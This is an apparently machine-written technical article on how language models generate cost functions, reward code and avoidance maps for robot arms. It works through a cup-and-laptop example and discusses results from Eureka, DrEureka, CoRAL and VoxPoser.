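# Language-model-written cost functions and avoidance maps for robot manipulation

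## Cost functions, avoidance maps and the part a language model plays

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with using arms to handle objects, for example to grasp a cup, carry it across a table and set it down. The arm needs a goal and a description of what to avoid on the way there. Engineers have usually written that description by hand, as a formula that gives bad states a high number or as a set of regions the arm may not enter. Since about 2023, researchers have been using language models to write it instead. These are the systems trained on text and code that underlie products such as GPT and Claude. The model receives a description or a picture of the scene and writes a program or marks a map, which the rest of the robot's software uses to keep the arm away from bad states and forbidden regions.

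### Policies, planners, rewards and costs

A robot's state includes the angles of its joints, the positions of the objects around it and whatever the gripper holds. An action, such as a small joint movement, puts the robot in a new state. A policy maps what the robot observes to its next action, and is now usually a trained neural network. A planner searches through possible paths before the arm moves and returns one with low cost. A\*, a common planner, searches a grid cell by cell, while RRT\* grows a tree of randomly chosen positions through continuous space.

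A cost function gives a state or an action a number for how undesirable it is. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write it in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Control engineers usually speak of minimising cost, while people in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, usually speak of maximising reward.

Safety work often uses both at once, with reward for progress on the task and cost for damage. The standard formulation keeps the two sums apart:

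$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy and τ is one run of the robot under it. At step t the robot receives reward r and incurs cost c. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs. The policy should maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within the budget d, the average cost the designer will tolerate. This is called a constrained Markov decision process, a formulation that *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) credits to Altman's 1999 work. To limit several kinds of damage, designers can give each its own cost and budget, as SafeVLA does for robot policies according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

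The formula leaves open where c comes from. Somebody, or something, has to write it.

### Hazards that a collision check misses

In most robot software, the cost function treats damage only as a matter of collisions. A collision checker tests whether the shape of the arm and its load overlaps the shape of any obstacle. It can detect that a cup will knock over a vase, but not that carrying a cup of water a hand's breadth above an open laptop is risky, because the shapes never touch. The danger there depends on what the objects are, since cups can spill and water ruins electronics.

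Roboticists call hazards of this sort semantic. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic safety from physical safety. They include omitted constraints under semantic safety, meaning unstated rules that are needed to keep a plausible motion from doing harm. Such rules are awkward to write by hand because they depend on pairs of objects. For example, a robot may carry a dry sponge over the laptop, and it may carry a cup of water under a balloon but not a lit candle.

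Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, tested a safety filter (a layer that alters commands so that the robot stays within a safe set) on a real arm. A person steered the gripper by remote control, holding a cup of water, through a scene with a laptop and books. Without the filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps. This fell to 41.9% when the filter used only geometric constraints, and to 0% when it also used semantic constraints supplied by a language model. Each figure is an average over five trajectories. The semantic breaches were counted against the model's own constraints, so the 0% is evidence that the filter enforced them, but much weaker evidence that they were the right constraints.

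More capable models have not made the problem go away. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let general-purpose models drive a simulated arm directly, with no safety policy in their instructions. One group of tasks called for a safe route or a safe way of handling something; in one of them the robot had to put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in between. On that group GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had harm rates between 22% and 52%, against 9% to 18% over the whole benchmark. (Zhu and colleagues count a path that crosses a protected object as harm even if nothing spills, which seems the right convention for a hazard that strikes only some of the time.)

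Benchmark scores can leave all of this out. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) reports 91.9% collision avoidance for a coding agent, a language model that controls the robot by writing and running programs. The benchmark scores collisions, so a robot that carries water over a laptop without hitting anything would get a perfect score.

### A cup, a laptop and two paths

The trade-offs can be calculated exactly in an invented scene. A robot arm has to move a cup of water from (0, 0) to a coaster at (0.6, 0), with positions in metres as seen from above. An open laptop covers x from 0.2 to 0.4 and y from −0.15 to 0.15. The arm lifts the cup high enough to clear the screen, so no path collides with anything.

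The straight path is 0.6 m long, and 0.2 m of it lies over the laptop. The detour goes to the near corner of the laptop at (0.2, 0.15), a distance of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25 m, then 0.2 m along the edge, then another 0.25 m to the coaster. That makes 0.7 m, none of it over the laptop. (A real system would add a margin, since the cup has some width.)

A few lines of Python describe the danger:

```python
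def over_laptop(x, y):
    return 0.2 < x < 0.4 and -0.15 < y < 0.15

def cost_per_metre(x, y, w):
    return 1 + (w if over_laptop(x, y) else 0)
```

The upper function is a constraint predicate: it returns true or false for whether a position is forbidden. The lower one turns the same fact into a soft penalty, a cost that progress on the task can outweigh. Every metre of travel costs 1, and every metre over the laptop costs a further w. The straight path then costs 0.6 + 0.2w and the detour costs 0.7, so the detour wins only if

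$$0.6 + 0.2w > 0.7,\quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.5.$$

At w = 0.4, the straight path has a cost of 0.68, and the planner moves the water over the keyboard. At w = 0.6, the straight path's cost rises to 0.72, and the planner goes around the laptop. Paths that cross only a corner of the laptop never have a lower cost than both the straight path and the detour, so the threshold for switching between those two holds for the whole search.

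The threshold of 0.5 is the ratio of 0.1 m of extra travel to 0.2 m less exposure, and it applies only to this scene. If the laptop were twice as wide, reaching from y = −0.3 to y = 0.3, the detour would grow to about 0.92 m and the threshold to about 1.6. With w = 1, well above the original threshold, the robot would now carry water over the wider laptop, because the detour is longer even though the hazard is just as serious. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains arm policies to avoid collisions, criticizes fixed penalties in general because the outcome depends on a hand-picked weight, and a high-reward path can still be preferred even when it exceeds the safety budget.

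One remedy is to let the training algorithm adjust the weight w, called a Lagrange multiplier, raising it whenever average cost exceeds the budget d and lowering it otherwise. This approximately solves the constrained problem given earlier, but that problem limits only the average cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget. For example, suppose cost is the distance in metres travelled over the laptop, d = 0.1, there is no discounting, and the reward favours short paths. The best policy then chooses at random, carrying the water straight over the laptop in half the runs and round the corner in the other half. Its average path is 0.65 m long, and its expected cost is exactly 0.1, which satisfies the constraint.

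For this reason, the 2021 review by Brunke and colleagues ranks a limit on expected cost at the lowest of its three levels of safety, alongside penalties. At this level, the system only encourages compliance. At the middle level the constraint holds with some stated probability, and at the top level it holds at every step. Setting the budget to zero closes the coin-flip loophole, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set the budget to zero in their training problem in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*.

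A hard limit is a condition that a motion must satisfy, regardless of what breaking it would gain. In the scene, the planner discards every position where `over_laptop` is true and searches the rest, which rules out the straight path whatever the value of w. The drawback is that this can leave no path at all. If tall vases block both sides of the laptop, the robot has to stop or ask, whereas a planner with a soft penalty would carry the water over the laptop.

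Whether a hard or soft constraint is better depends on how much harm a single violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcaution. It recommends soft constraints for preferences, exploration in simulation and violations the system can recover from. It advises using both, with soft shaping during training and a hard filter when the robot runs.

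Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, draw the line elsewhere. Collisions are a hard limit for them and meaning is a soft penalty. Their planner minimises

$$J_{\text{motion}} + \lambda\int V\,ds,$$

where J_motion collects the usual costs such as path length, V is the semantic risk at each point of the path and λ is its weight. The cup-and-laptop sum is the special case in which V is 1 over the laptop and 0 elsewhere, with λ in the role of w. They ran almost the same scene in a simulated kitchen. The collision-only planner carried the water directly above the laptop on a path of 0.68 m; the risk-aware planner took 0.91 m to go round. Scored against a separate risk map that people had drawn up, the highest risk on the path fell from 0.999 to 0.691 and the average from 0.580 to 0.408. That is a real improvement, though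 a smaller one than the word "detour" suggests. Lee and colleagues attribute the remainder to the human map, which spreads risk widely around the laptop.

### Where a language model can enter

Someone has to notice that the laptop matters, find its edges, and decide whether avoiding it should be a weighted term in the cost function or a hard constraint. A language model can do some or all of this in four ways.

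A language model can write the code for a cost function like `cost_per_metre`, including the value of w. A training algorithm or a controller then works to keep the total low. *Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write rewards for simulated robots, and Xue and colleagues use one to write costs.

A language model can fill in an avoidance map, a grid over the scene in which each cell holds a penalty for entering it. Suppose the arm is carrying water near a laptop. With cells 5 cm across, the laptop covers 24 of them seen from above. Spilled water would fall, so the cells above those 24 also need a penalty, up to the height at which the arm works. A planner then looks for a route through the grid with a low total penalty. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known system of this kind.

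A language model can supply a hard limit. In *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025), the model turns an instruction about what not to do into a Python function that returns true or false, and A\* or RRT\* plans around the region where it returns true. If A\* searches its whole grid without reaching the goal, no permitted path exists on that grid. The tests used a simulated wheeled robot with no arm, in a house. The semantic filter that Brunke and colleagues ran on a real arm also imposes hard limits on where the gripper may go, but its language model writes no code. The model identifies unsafe relations, such as a cup of water being above a laptop, and conventional software turns each one into a region of space.

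Alternatively, the model can judge each action directly, without constraint code. If the planned action is to carry the cup along the straight path, a model takes the camera images and the plan as input and outputs a safety score. A low score blocks the move. Zhu and colleagues built their safeguard this way.

The first three approaches are more alike than their literatures suggest. All three could use the function `over_laptop`, but in different software: a learner weighs it against reward, a planner adds it up along a path, and a search excludes paths that enter the region it marks. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) treats them as a single way for a model to guide motion, in which the model specifies the requirements and a solver finds the trajectory. Direct model judgment differs from all three because it produces nothing that a person could read before the arm moves.

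Researchers disagree on three points. The first is whether anyone can check generated constraint code before a robot relies on it. Xue and colleagues warn that a cost function taken directly from the model may be unreliable, and they test theirs against recorded data. The second is how well such code works in unusual scenes. Lee and colleagues give an example with a shelf between the cup and the laptop. The shelf makes carrying water over the laptop much less risky, but `over_laptop` still returns true. The third is whether written constraints work better than asking a model about each action, which takes the current scene into account but requires a model call every time.

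## Reward and cost code that a robot is trained or steered by

One argument for having a language model write the objective as code is speed. Ten times a second, the controller in *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) simulates 256 short motions of a robot arm, each 32 steps long. Every step needs a cost, so the cost function runs about 82,000 times a second. The language model answers only about once a second, which is too slow to score each step itself, so it writes the cost function beforehand as a few lines of Python that the controller can run fast enough.

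People can also read code. *Eureka* prints a reward for a simulated hand that turns an object to a target orientation. A later revision of that reward adds a term named `angular_velocity_penalty`, which equals exp(−5(v − 0.5)) once the object's spin speed v exceeds 0.5. The penalty is close to 1 just above that threshold but falls to 0.007 at v = 1.5, so the term discourages moderate spinning and barely penalizes fast spinning. Given the term's name, this is presumably the reverse of the intended effect. A careful reader can find the error in a single line of code, which would not be possible if the reward were a neural network with the same flaw.

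Reward and cost code is easy to improve by trial and error. If the arm moves too cautiously, a person or a model can lower one weight, run the robot again and compare the results.

The systems that appeared in 2023 differ mainly in how much of the reward code the model writes. Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues, limits the model to calling reward functions that engineers wrote in advance. The model first fills in a template that describes the motion, stating, for example, that the palm should be close to the kettle's handle. A second prompt is then used to turn this description into function calls, and a controller acts on the result without any training. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, lets the model write the whole reward program from a compact description of the environment and revises the program using people's comments. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026),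 Text2Reward's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

### Searching for a reward

*Eureka* did away with both the templates and the person. Reward design is largely guesswork even for experts: in a survey that it cites, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. The idea was to hand the guessing to a model. Formally, the search looks for

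$$\max_R\ F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

where R is a piece of reward code, 𝒜 trains a policy on R in the simulator M, and F scores the finished policy on the task. For an arm opening a cabinet door, F is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. Training on F directly rarely works, because an arm that moves at random almost never opens a door and so gets nothing to learn from. R has to give partial credit, for example for bringing the hand closer to the handle.

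One round of the search goes like this:

1. The model, GPT-4, receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. The code supplies the variable names, such as `fingertip_pos`, that a reward may use.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Some do not run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 did.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each working function.
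4. F scores the policies, and the reward behind the best one wins.
5. Software summarises how training on the winning reward went, listing the value of each reward component and of F at intervals. The model reads the winning code and the summary, and writes 16 new variants.

The search runs five times from scratch, with five rounds each time. This requires up to 400 training runs per task before the final evaluation.

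The written summary matters because F alone shows that a reward failed but not why. If the rotation component rises during training while the distance component stays flat, the model can identify which line to change. When *Eureka*'s summaries contained only the values of F, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Repeated rounds also helped, as two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32.

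*Eureka* compared its generated rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, across 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. The generated rewards did at least as well on all nine tasks from the Isaac simulator and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks, in which a pair of robot hands do things like passing an object or opening a bottle. The often-repeated claim that *Eureka* beat human experts on 83% of tasks is based on these 24 of the 29 tasks, so that figure appears to include ties. Many of the winning rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones, and a few worked better despite a negative correlation. In a further test, a simulated hand trained in stages on a generated reward learned to spin a pen for many cycles.

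On the harder tasks, the free-form code easily outperformed a version of Language to Rewards that had access to pieces of the human rewards. The templated reward for a running humanoid, for instance, consisted of three calls that set torso height, speed and heading, and training on it did no better than training on F alone.

These results all come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and are best read as historical. Later work has mostly changed the search method. *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel copies of the model different roles, on the grounds that *Eureka* and its successors treat the model as an undifferentiated source of samples. Removing the dependence on F has proved harder.

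### How a simulated score weeds out safety terms

F measures only task success, so a policy that yanks the cabinet door open earns the same 1 as one that eases it open. Suppose two of the 16 candidate rewards are identical except that one penalises motor torque. If the penalty makes the task even slightly harder to learn, the version without it wins. The prompt for the next round keeps only the latest winner's code and its summary, so the torque penalty is lost unless the model happens to add it again.

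Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *DrEureka* when they tried to move such policies onto real robots. In simulation, a policy can often raise its score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

The advice in the prompt may push the same way. *Eureka* tells the model that if a component's value is nearly identical throughout training, then learning is unable to optimise it, and suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. A successful hazard penalty can look just like that. If the arm never carries water over the laptop, the penalty reads zero at every checkpoint, and the advice makes it a candidate for deletion. (This is an inference from the wording of the prompt. Nobody in these experiments measured how often a model drops a term for this reason.)

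The original work already suggested that a higher F does not always mean better behaviour. For the simulated humanoid, F is forward speed. In one experiment, a person watched the humanoid run and typed plain comments, which replaced the automatic summary. The resulting gait was slower but steadier, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two gaits preferred the slower one.

Ma and colleagues respond by asking for safety in the prompt, so that the model can include safety terms from the start and balance them against the rest of the reward. Safety terms can also be added by hand after the search, but then someone has to choose them, and a penalty on the wrong scale can outweigh the task terms and leave the robot barely moving.

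They tested the instruction on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to run forward at 2 m/s. The plain prompt gave only the speed and direction. The safety prompt added that the policy would run on a real robot, so the robot should stay steady, keep its torso level at a height of about 0.34 m, and move its legs smoothly within their joint limits. To isolate the effect of the prompt, they trained both policies without varying the simulator's physics.

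| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without it | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran faster while dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line, so choosing between the two rewards by simulated speed would have selected the one that failed.

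It is less clear what the instruction contributed. The reward written without it already included some safety terms, which penalised abrupt changes of command and fast rotation of the body. It lacked terms for torso height, posture and joint limits, all of which the safety prompt specified. The experiment therefore shows that a model can turn an engineer's list of requirements into working code. It is weaker evidence that a model would come up with the list if told only to be safe.

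The two rewards also differ in form. The uninstructed reward is a sum, in which extra speed can pay for rougher movement. The instructed one is a product of five factors:

$$R = R_{\text{speed}}\times R_{\text{height}}\times R_{\text{posture}}\times R_{\text{joint limits}}\times R_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The joint-limit factor is 0 whenever any joint is out of range, so the reward for that step is 0 however well the robot runs. The height factor is exp(−5 × error), so a torso 10 cm too low loses 39% of the reward at any speed. This is still a soft penalty, since a policy could accept some bad steps to get good ones later, but within a step it is much harder to offset a violation by running well.

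The instruction also does not change how candidate rewards are judged. F for the running task is still computed from forward speed alone. The safety terms survive because the model writes them into the candidates, which leaves fewer unsafe rewards to select from.

The experiment closest to arm manipulation, in which a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds, had mixed results. Among policies trained with a range of physics settings chosen by the model, the best turned the cube by 9.4 radians and the average by 4.7, compared with 3.2 for a human-designed set-up. However, the average policy held on to the cube for only 16.3 seconds, whereas the human-designed one never dropped it. The reward code also defines a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular-velocity penalty but never uses it.

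Stronger models alone do not seem to solve the problem. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, ran a reward search in the style of *Eureka* with GPT-6 Astra on legged and character robots. In their study, 57 participants rated its behaviours 2.10 on average, against 3.97 for a method that also gives the robot a reference motion to imitate and revises that motion after each trial. The joints accelerated about five times as hard under the reward-only search. One would expect such jerky motion when the reward alone has to describe good behaviour.

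Another option is to change the feedback the language model gets on each candidate. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, gives the model several measures after each training round so that it can fix a specific weakness. Xue and colleagues instead test each generated cost function against recorded data. Either approach helps only with hazards that somebody has thought to measure or record; spills, for example, won't show up in a simulator that doesn't include water.

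### Costs that steer an arm directly

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that each call to the language model in a reward search leads to thousands of neural network training updates before anyone learns whether the change helped. By contrast, a controller that plans while the robot moves can use a new cost function at its next planning step.

Cicek and colleagues built a system for tasks that depend on contact, such as sliding a cutting board until its handle sticks out over the table's edge and then picking it up. A vision-language model estimates masses and friction in the scene. GPT-4o then writes the cost function, and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) finds motions that keep the cost low.

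MPPI starts from the motion it planned a moment ago. It makes 256 copies, adds random noise to each and simulates them all. The cost function gives each copy k a total cost S_k, which determines its weight:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{-S_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/T}}$$

The new plan is the old one plus the weighted average of the random changes. The arm carries out only the first step, and then the procedure repeats. The temperature T determines how strongly the lowest-cost copies dominate the average. Cicek and colleagues reset T at every cycle so that the weight is spread over the equivalent of about 51 copies, because they cannot know in advance whether the model's costs will be near 5 or 5,000. As a result, multiplying every term by ten changes almost nothing, and what matters is the ratio between the terms.

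MPPI needs no derivatives, so the cost can contain `if` statements and sudden jumps, which is convenient when a language model writes it. However, standard MPPI has no way to specify forbidden states separately from the cost. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) describes the usual workaround of turning such rules into penalties, and warns that arbitrarily large penalties can make the robot overcautious. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) lists two other remedies: steering the random samples towards safe motions, or passing the chosen command through a safety filter.

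A simple generated cost has the form

$$\sum_{t}\Big[w_d\,\lVert p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{obj}}(t)\rVert^2+w_c\,\mathbb{I}\{\text{no contact at }t\}+w_u\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

The terms penalise the object's distance from its target, loss of contact and large commands. 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The model sets the weights and can add other terms.

The printed cost function for the cutting board is longer. A variable r moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the handle comes clear of the table and the board settles. While r is near 0, the code adds a penalty of 22 whenever the gripper loses contact with the board, and also penalizes sliding sideways or twisting. As r approaches 1, it penalizes misalignment with the handle and rewards lifting. It has no term for other objects on the table. If the simulator supplies no contact reading, the code assumes contact, so it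 omits the penalty of 22 without an error message.

Cicek and colleagues ran ten trials of each task in simulation and ten on a real Franka arm. After repeated failures, the model receives the recent history and the failing code, and can rewrite the cost or correct its estimates of mass and friction. The "no revision" column gives the results without this step. The human expert wrote a separate cost for each stage of a task.

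| Successes out of 10 | Full system | No revision | Language to Rewards | Expert | Full system, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and pick up a cutting board | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 10 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with constant force | 9 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Flip a box | 9 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
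| Total out of 60 | 50 | 25 | 29 | 57 | 46 |

Without revision, the system did slightly worse overall than Language to Rewards, so most of its advantage seems to come from rewriting the cost function after failures. That is a problem for safety, because a robot can't undo a spill the way it can retry a failed push. The scores in the table measure task completion, not hazard avoidance.

The results also depend on accurate object positions. When the vision-language model estimated these positions in place of a dedicated tracker, the system failed all 60 simulated trials. On the real arm, a six-camera motion-capture system supplied the positions. A cost function that penalizes being above a laptop depends just as much on the laptop's coordinates.

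Two kinds of mistake recurred in the generated code. The model sometimes gave one term a thousand times the weight of another, so the controller in effect ignored the smaller one. It also wrote incomplete conditions for moving to the next stage, such as starting to grasp once any part of the board stuck out, even if the handle was not yet clear. Cicek and colleagues reduced the weight problem by asking the model to justify its weights and keep them roughly between 0.1 and 10, though the weights in the cutting-board cost they print still range from 0.001 for effort to 32 for lifting. Weighting mistakes are easy to make partly because weights on quantities with different units are hard to compare.

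### The cup and the laptop as a running cost

The same kind of cost can be written for moving the cup of water from (0, 0) to a coaster at (0.6, 0), with a laptop in between. The function from before, `over_laptop`, returns true for positions above the laptop.

```python
def step_cost(x, y, move, w_goal=1.0, w_laptop=0.5, w_effort=1.0):
    distance = math.hypot(0.6 - x, y)
    return (w_goal * distance
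            + w_laptop * over_laptop(x, y)
            + w_effort * move ** 2)
```

Suppose the cup moves 5 cm per step. The straight path takes 12 steps, three of which end above the laptop, and the detour round the corner takes 14. The totals are:

| Term | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance still to go | 3.30 | 4.21 |
| Over the laptop | 1.50 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4.83 | 4.25 |

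The detour has the lower cost, and would for any laptop weight above about 0.31. Suppose the arm is slow, and the model doubles `w_goal` in the next revision to speed it up. The straight path then has a cost of 8.13 and the detour 8.46, so the arm carries the water over the keyboard, even though the laptop safety term hasn't changed. A person who reviewed only that term would find nothing wrong, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

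The cup's path also depends on how many steps ahead the controller plans. If it plans only four, the cup moves up to the laptop's edge at (0.2, 0) and stops. Going round means first moving sideways, away from the coaster, and the cup can't make up that added cost within four steps, so waiting has a lower total cost. With five steps, going round has the lower cost. The 32 steps that Cicek and colleagues use would be plenty here, but a wider obstacle needs more steps.

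The averaging in MPPI can also turn good paths into a bad one. With a temperature of 0.2 and only these two paths as candidates, the detour gets 95% of the weight and the straight path 5%, which is fine. But the scene is symmetrical, so an equally good detour runs around the other side of the laptop. If MPPI gives both detours the same weight, their average is the straight line across the middle. Random noise usually breaks the tie, and one side takes over. Still, the basic method never scores the averaged motion before the arm takes its first step, so the arm can follow a high-cost path even when every sampled path has a low cost.

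### Terms the model cannot remove

One way to protect a safety term is to keep the model from writing its formula. *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a library of 12 cost terms, such as the distance between two points, the angle between two axes and whether the gripper is holding an object. The model picks terms for each stage of the task and sets their targets and weights, but it does not write formulas, which rules out mistakes like the penalty that shrinks with speed. The method also divides each error by a scale in its own units before weighting it, so that errors in centimetres and radians are comparable.

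The software adds a fixed set of penalties to every stage, for abrupt commands, fast joint motion, large contact forces and disturbing objects that the model did not list as ones to move. Revisions cannot remove these penalties, but the model could still outweigh them because it sets the other weights and the planner adds all the terms together.

In the system built by Lu and colleagues, the program can also be revised before the real robot moves. The system tries the program in a simulated copy of the scene and returns statistics from failed attempts to the language model. Failures in simulation are safer than failures on the real table, but the simulation includes only the physics that someone built into it. Across four tabletop tasks, Lu and colleagues report success in 90% of simulated trials with at most two rounds of feedback and in 97.5% with up to five. On the real arm, the success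 rate was 80% with people deliberately disturbing the scene.

The restriction limits what the model can express. The library includes a penalty for a point outside a box but none for a point inside one. To keep the cup away from the laptop, the model would have to divide the trip into stages and hold the cup to one side with a term for the gap along one axis. The fixed penalties would not help because carrying water above the laptop does not disturb it.

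## Maps that mark where the robot should not go

The function `over_laptop` has the laptop's coordinates written into it, but on a real table the laptop could be anywhere. An avoidance map instead combines a language model's general knowledge, such as that water ruins laptops, with object locations from a vision model. The language model lists the objects that matter and sets the penalties, the vision model locates the objects, and ordinary code writes the penalties into the grid that the planner searches.

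Unlike a labelled image, the grid can mark empty space. Lee and colleagues compared their 3D risk map with a method that colours the pixels of a camera image by risk, using the same objects and risk weights for both. The coloured image marked the laptop's visible surface but not the air above it, which has no pixels of its own.

When objects move, code can also update the map without calling the language model again. A person can view the map as a coloured overlay before the arm moves.

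### From an instruction to a map

VoxPoser started from the observation that language models are poorly suited to writing motor commands, which change many times a second, but good at working out what a motion should approach and what it should avoid. Given the instruction to open the top drawer and watch out for the vase, the system goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the instruction into sub-tasks, such as grasping the handle and pulling the drawer open.
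2. For each sub-task, GPT-4 writes short Python programs, one for each map the sub-task needs. An affordance map draws the gripper towards a place and an avoidance map keeps it away from one. Further maps set the gripper's rotation, its speed and whether it is open.
3. The programs call a function named `detect` with a word such as "vase". An open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects named in free text, draws a box around the vase. Two more vision models trace its outline and follow it from frame to frame, and depth cameras turn the outline into 3D positions.
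4. The programs fill the maps. The affordance and avoidance maps are grids of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels (small cubes), so each holds a million numbers, all zero at the start. A single line of code can give a high value to every voxel within so many centimetres of the vase.
5. Fixed code smooths both maps. In the affordance map, values now change gradually with distance from the target, so there is a slope to follow from anywhere in the scene. A Gaussian filter blurs the avoidance map, which puts a margin around each hazard.
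6. The planner normalises the two maps and combines them, with a weight of 2 for affordance and 1 for avoidance.
7. A greedy search picks a sequence of gripper positions with low cost. The arm moves to the first position, and the search starts again with fresh camera images, five times a second.

For the cup and the laptop, the program in step 4 might look like this:

```python
avoidance_map = get_empty_avoidance_map()
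laptop = detect('laptop')[0]
covered = laptop['occupancy_grid'].any(axis=2)  # laptop seen from above
avoidance_map[covered] = 1                      # the whole column of air
```

(The example is invented, though the two functions are VoxPoser's. The `[0]` selects the first laptop that the detector returns, so a second laptop on the table would get no penalty.)

Huang and colleagues define the cost of a path for the task as

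$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{task}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}V(p_j)$$

where p_j is the voxel that the gripper occupies at step j of n, and V is the value of that voxel, high near the target and low near hazards. In some sub-tasks p_j follows an object that the robot is moving instead of the gripper. The full problem adds the cost of the motion itself and requires that the arm can physically carry it out. Avoidance appears only inside the sum, so it is a soft penalty. With the weights from step 6, the cost of a single voxel is

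$$\text{cost}(p)=\text{avoidance}(p)-2\times\text{affordance}(p).$$

(Huang and colleagues describe this as the negative of a weighted sum of the two maps, which has the right sign only if avoidance enters the sum as a negative value.)

The cost function weights affordance twice as heavily as avoidance. Suppose the next step would raise affordance by 0.10 and avoidance by 0.15. The cost would change by 0.15 − 2 × 0.10 = −0.05, so the search would move the gripper nearer the hazard. It would reject the step only if avoidance rose by more than 0.20.

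If the normalising in step 6 rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the penalty the model writes for a lone hazard makes no difference, since 1 and 100 both become 1. With several hazards, the largest penalty sets the scale. For example, a vase with a penalty of 1 keeps that penalty until the program adds a candle with a penalty of 10, which reduces the vase's penalty to 0.1. The search will then pass much closer to the vase.

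Greedy search compares only the next positions, not whole routes, so the cup can get stuck in front of the laptop, as it did with the controller that planned only four steps ahead. Suppose the blur is 5 cm and affordance rises by 0.01 for each centimetre towards the coaster, which makes each centimetre forward worth 0.02. The cup then stops 8 or 9 cm before the laptop, where the blurred penalty starts to rise by more than 0.02 per centimetre. Repeating the search five times a second does not help, because the map does not change.

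VoxPoser also plans only the path of the end-effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. The map may keep the gripper clear of the vase while the elbow knocks it over. Huang and colleagues suggest planning for the whole arm instead.

The system keeps the generated code throughout a sub-task and reruns it on new observations, so if somebody moves the vase, the penalty moves with it. A hazard that appears during the sub-task gets no penalty if the code does not name it.

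### What VoxPoser's trials tested

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on five tasks with a real Franka arm. They ran each task ten times under normal conditions and ten times with disturbances, in which they pushed the arm, moved objects or undid the robot's progress. VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of undisturbed trials and 70% of disturbed ones. A baseline in which the language model could only call ready-made movements, such as going to a position or closing the gripper, succeeded in 24% and 0%. Most of VoxPoser's real-world errors came from perception.

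Only one of the five tasks tested avoidance. The robot had to move to the top of one household object while staying away from another. It succeeded in 9 of 10 undisturbed trials and 8 of 10 disturbed ones, while the baseline failed in all 20.

Huang and colleagues ran a larger test in simulation to see whether the method carries over to new instructions. The test used 2,766 different instructions across 13 tasks with coloured blocks, lines on the table and a cabinet. They sorted the tasks into those that involve handling objects and those with a spatial condition, such as slowing down near a certain block. One baseline was a neural network trained to produce cost maps directly from instructions.

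| | Success with familiar instructions and objects | Success with new instructions and objects |
|---|---|---|
| VoxPoser, handling objects | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| VoxPoser, spatial conditions | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| Trained network, handling objects | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained network, spatial conditions | 53.8% | 0.0% |

The trained network learned little beyond its own examples, whereas code written by a language model worked about as well on new wording as on old. This is the strongest evidence in the work for letting a language model write the map. However, the averages don't show that success was lower on some tasks. The gripper succeeded in 85% to 90% of episodes when it had to keep a stated distance from a block while moving somewhere, but in 45% to 55% when it had to push one block while staying away from another. Pushing with nothing to avoid succeeded in 75% to 80%.

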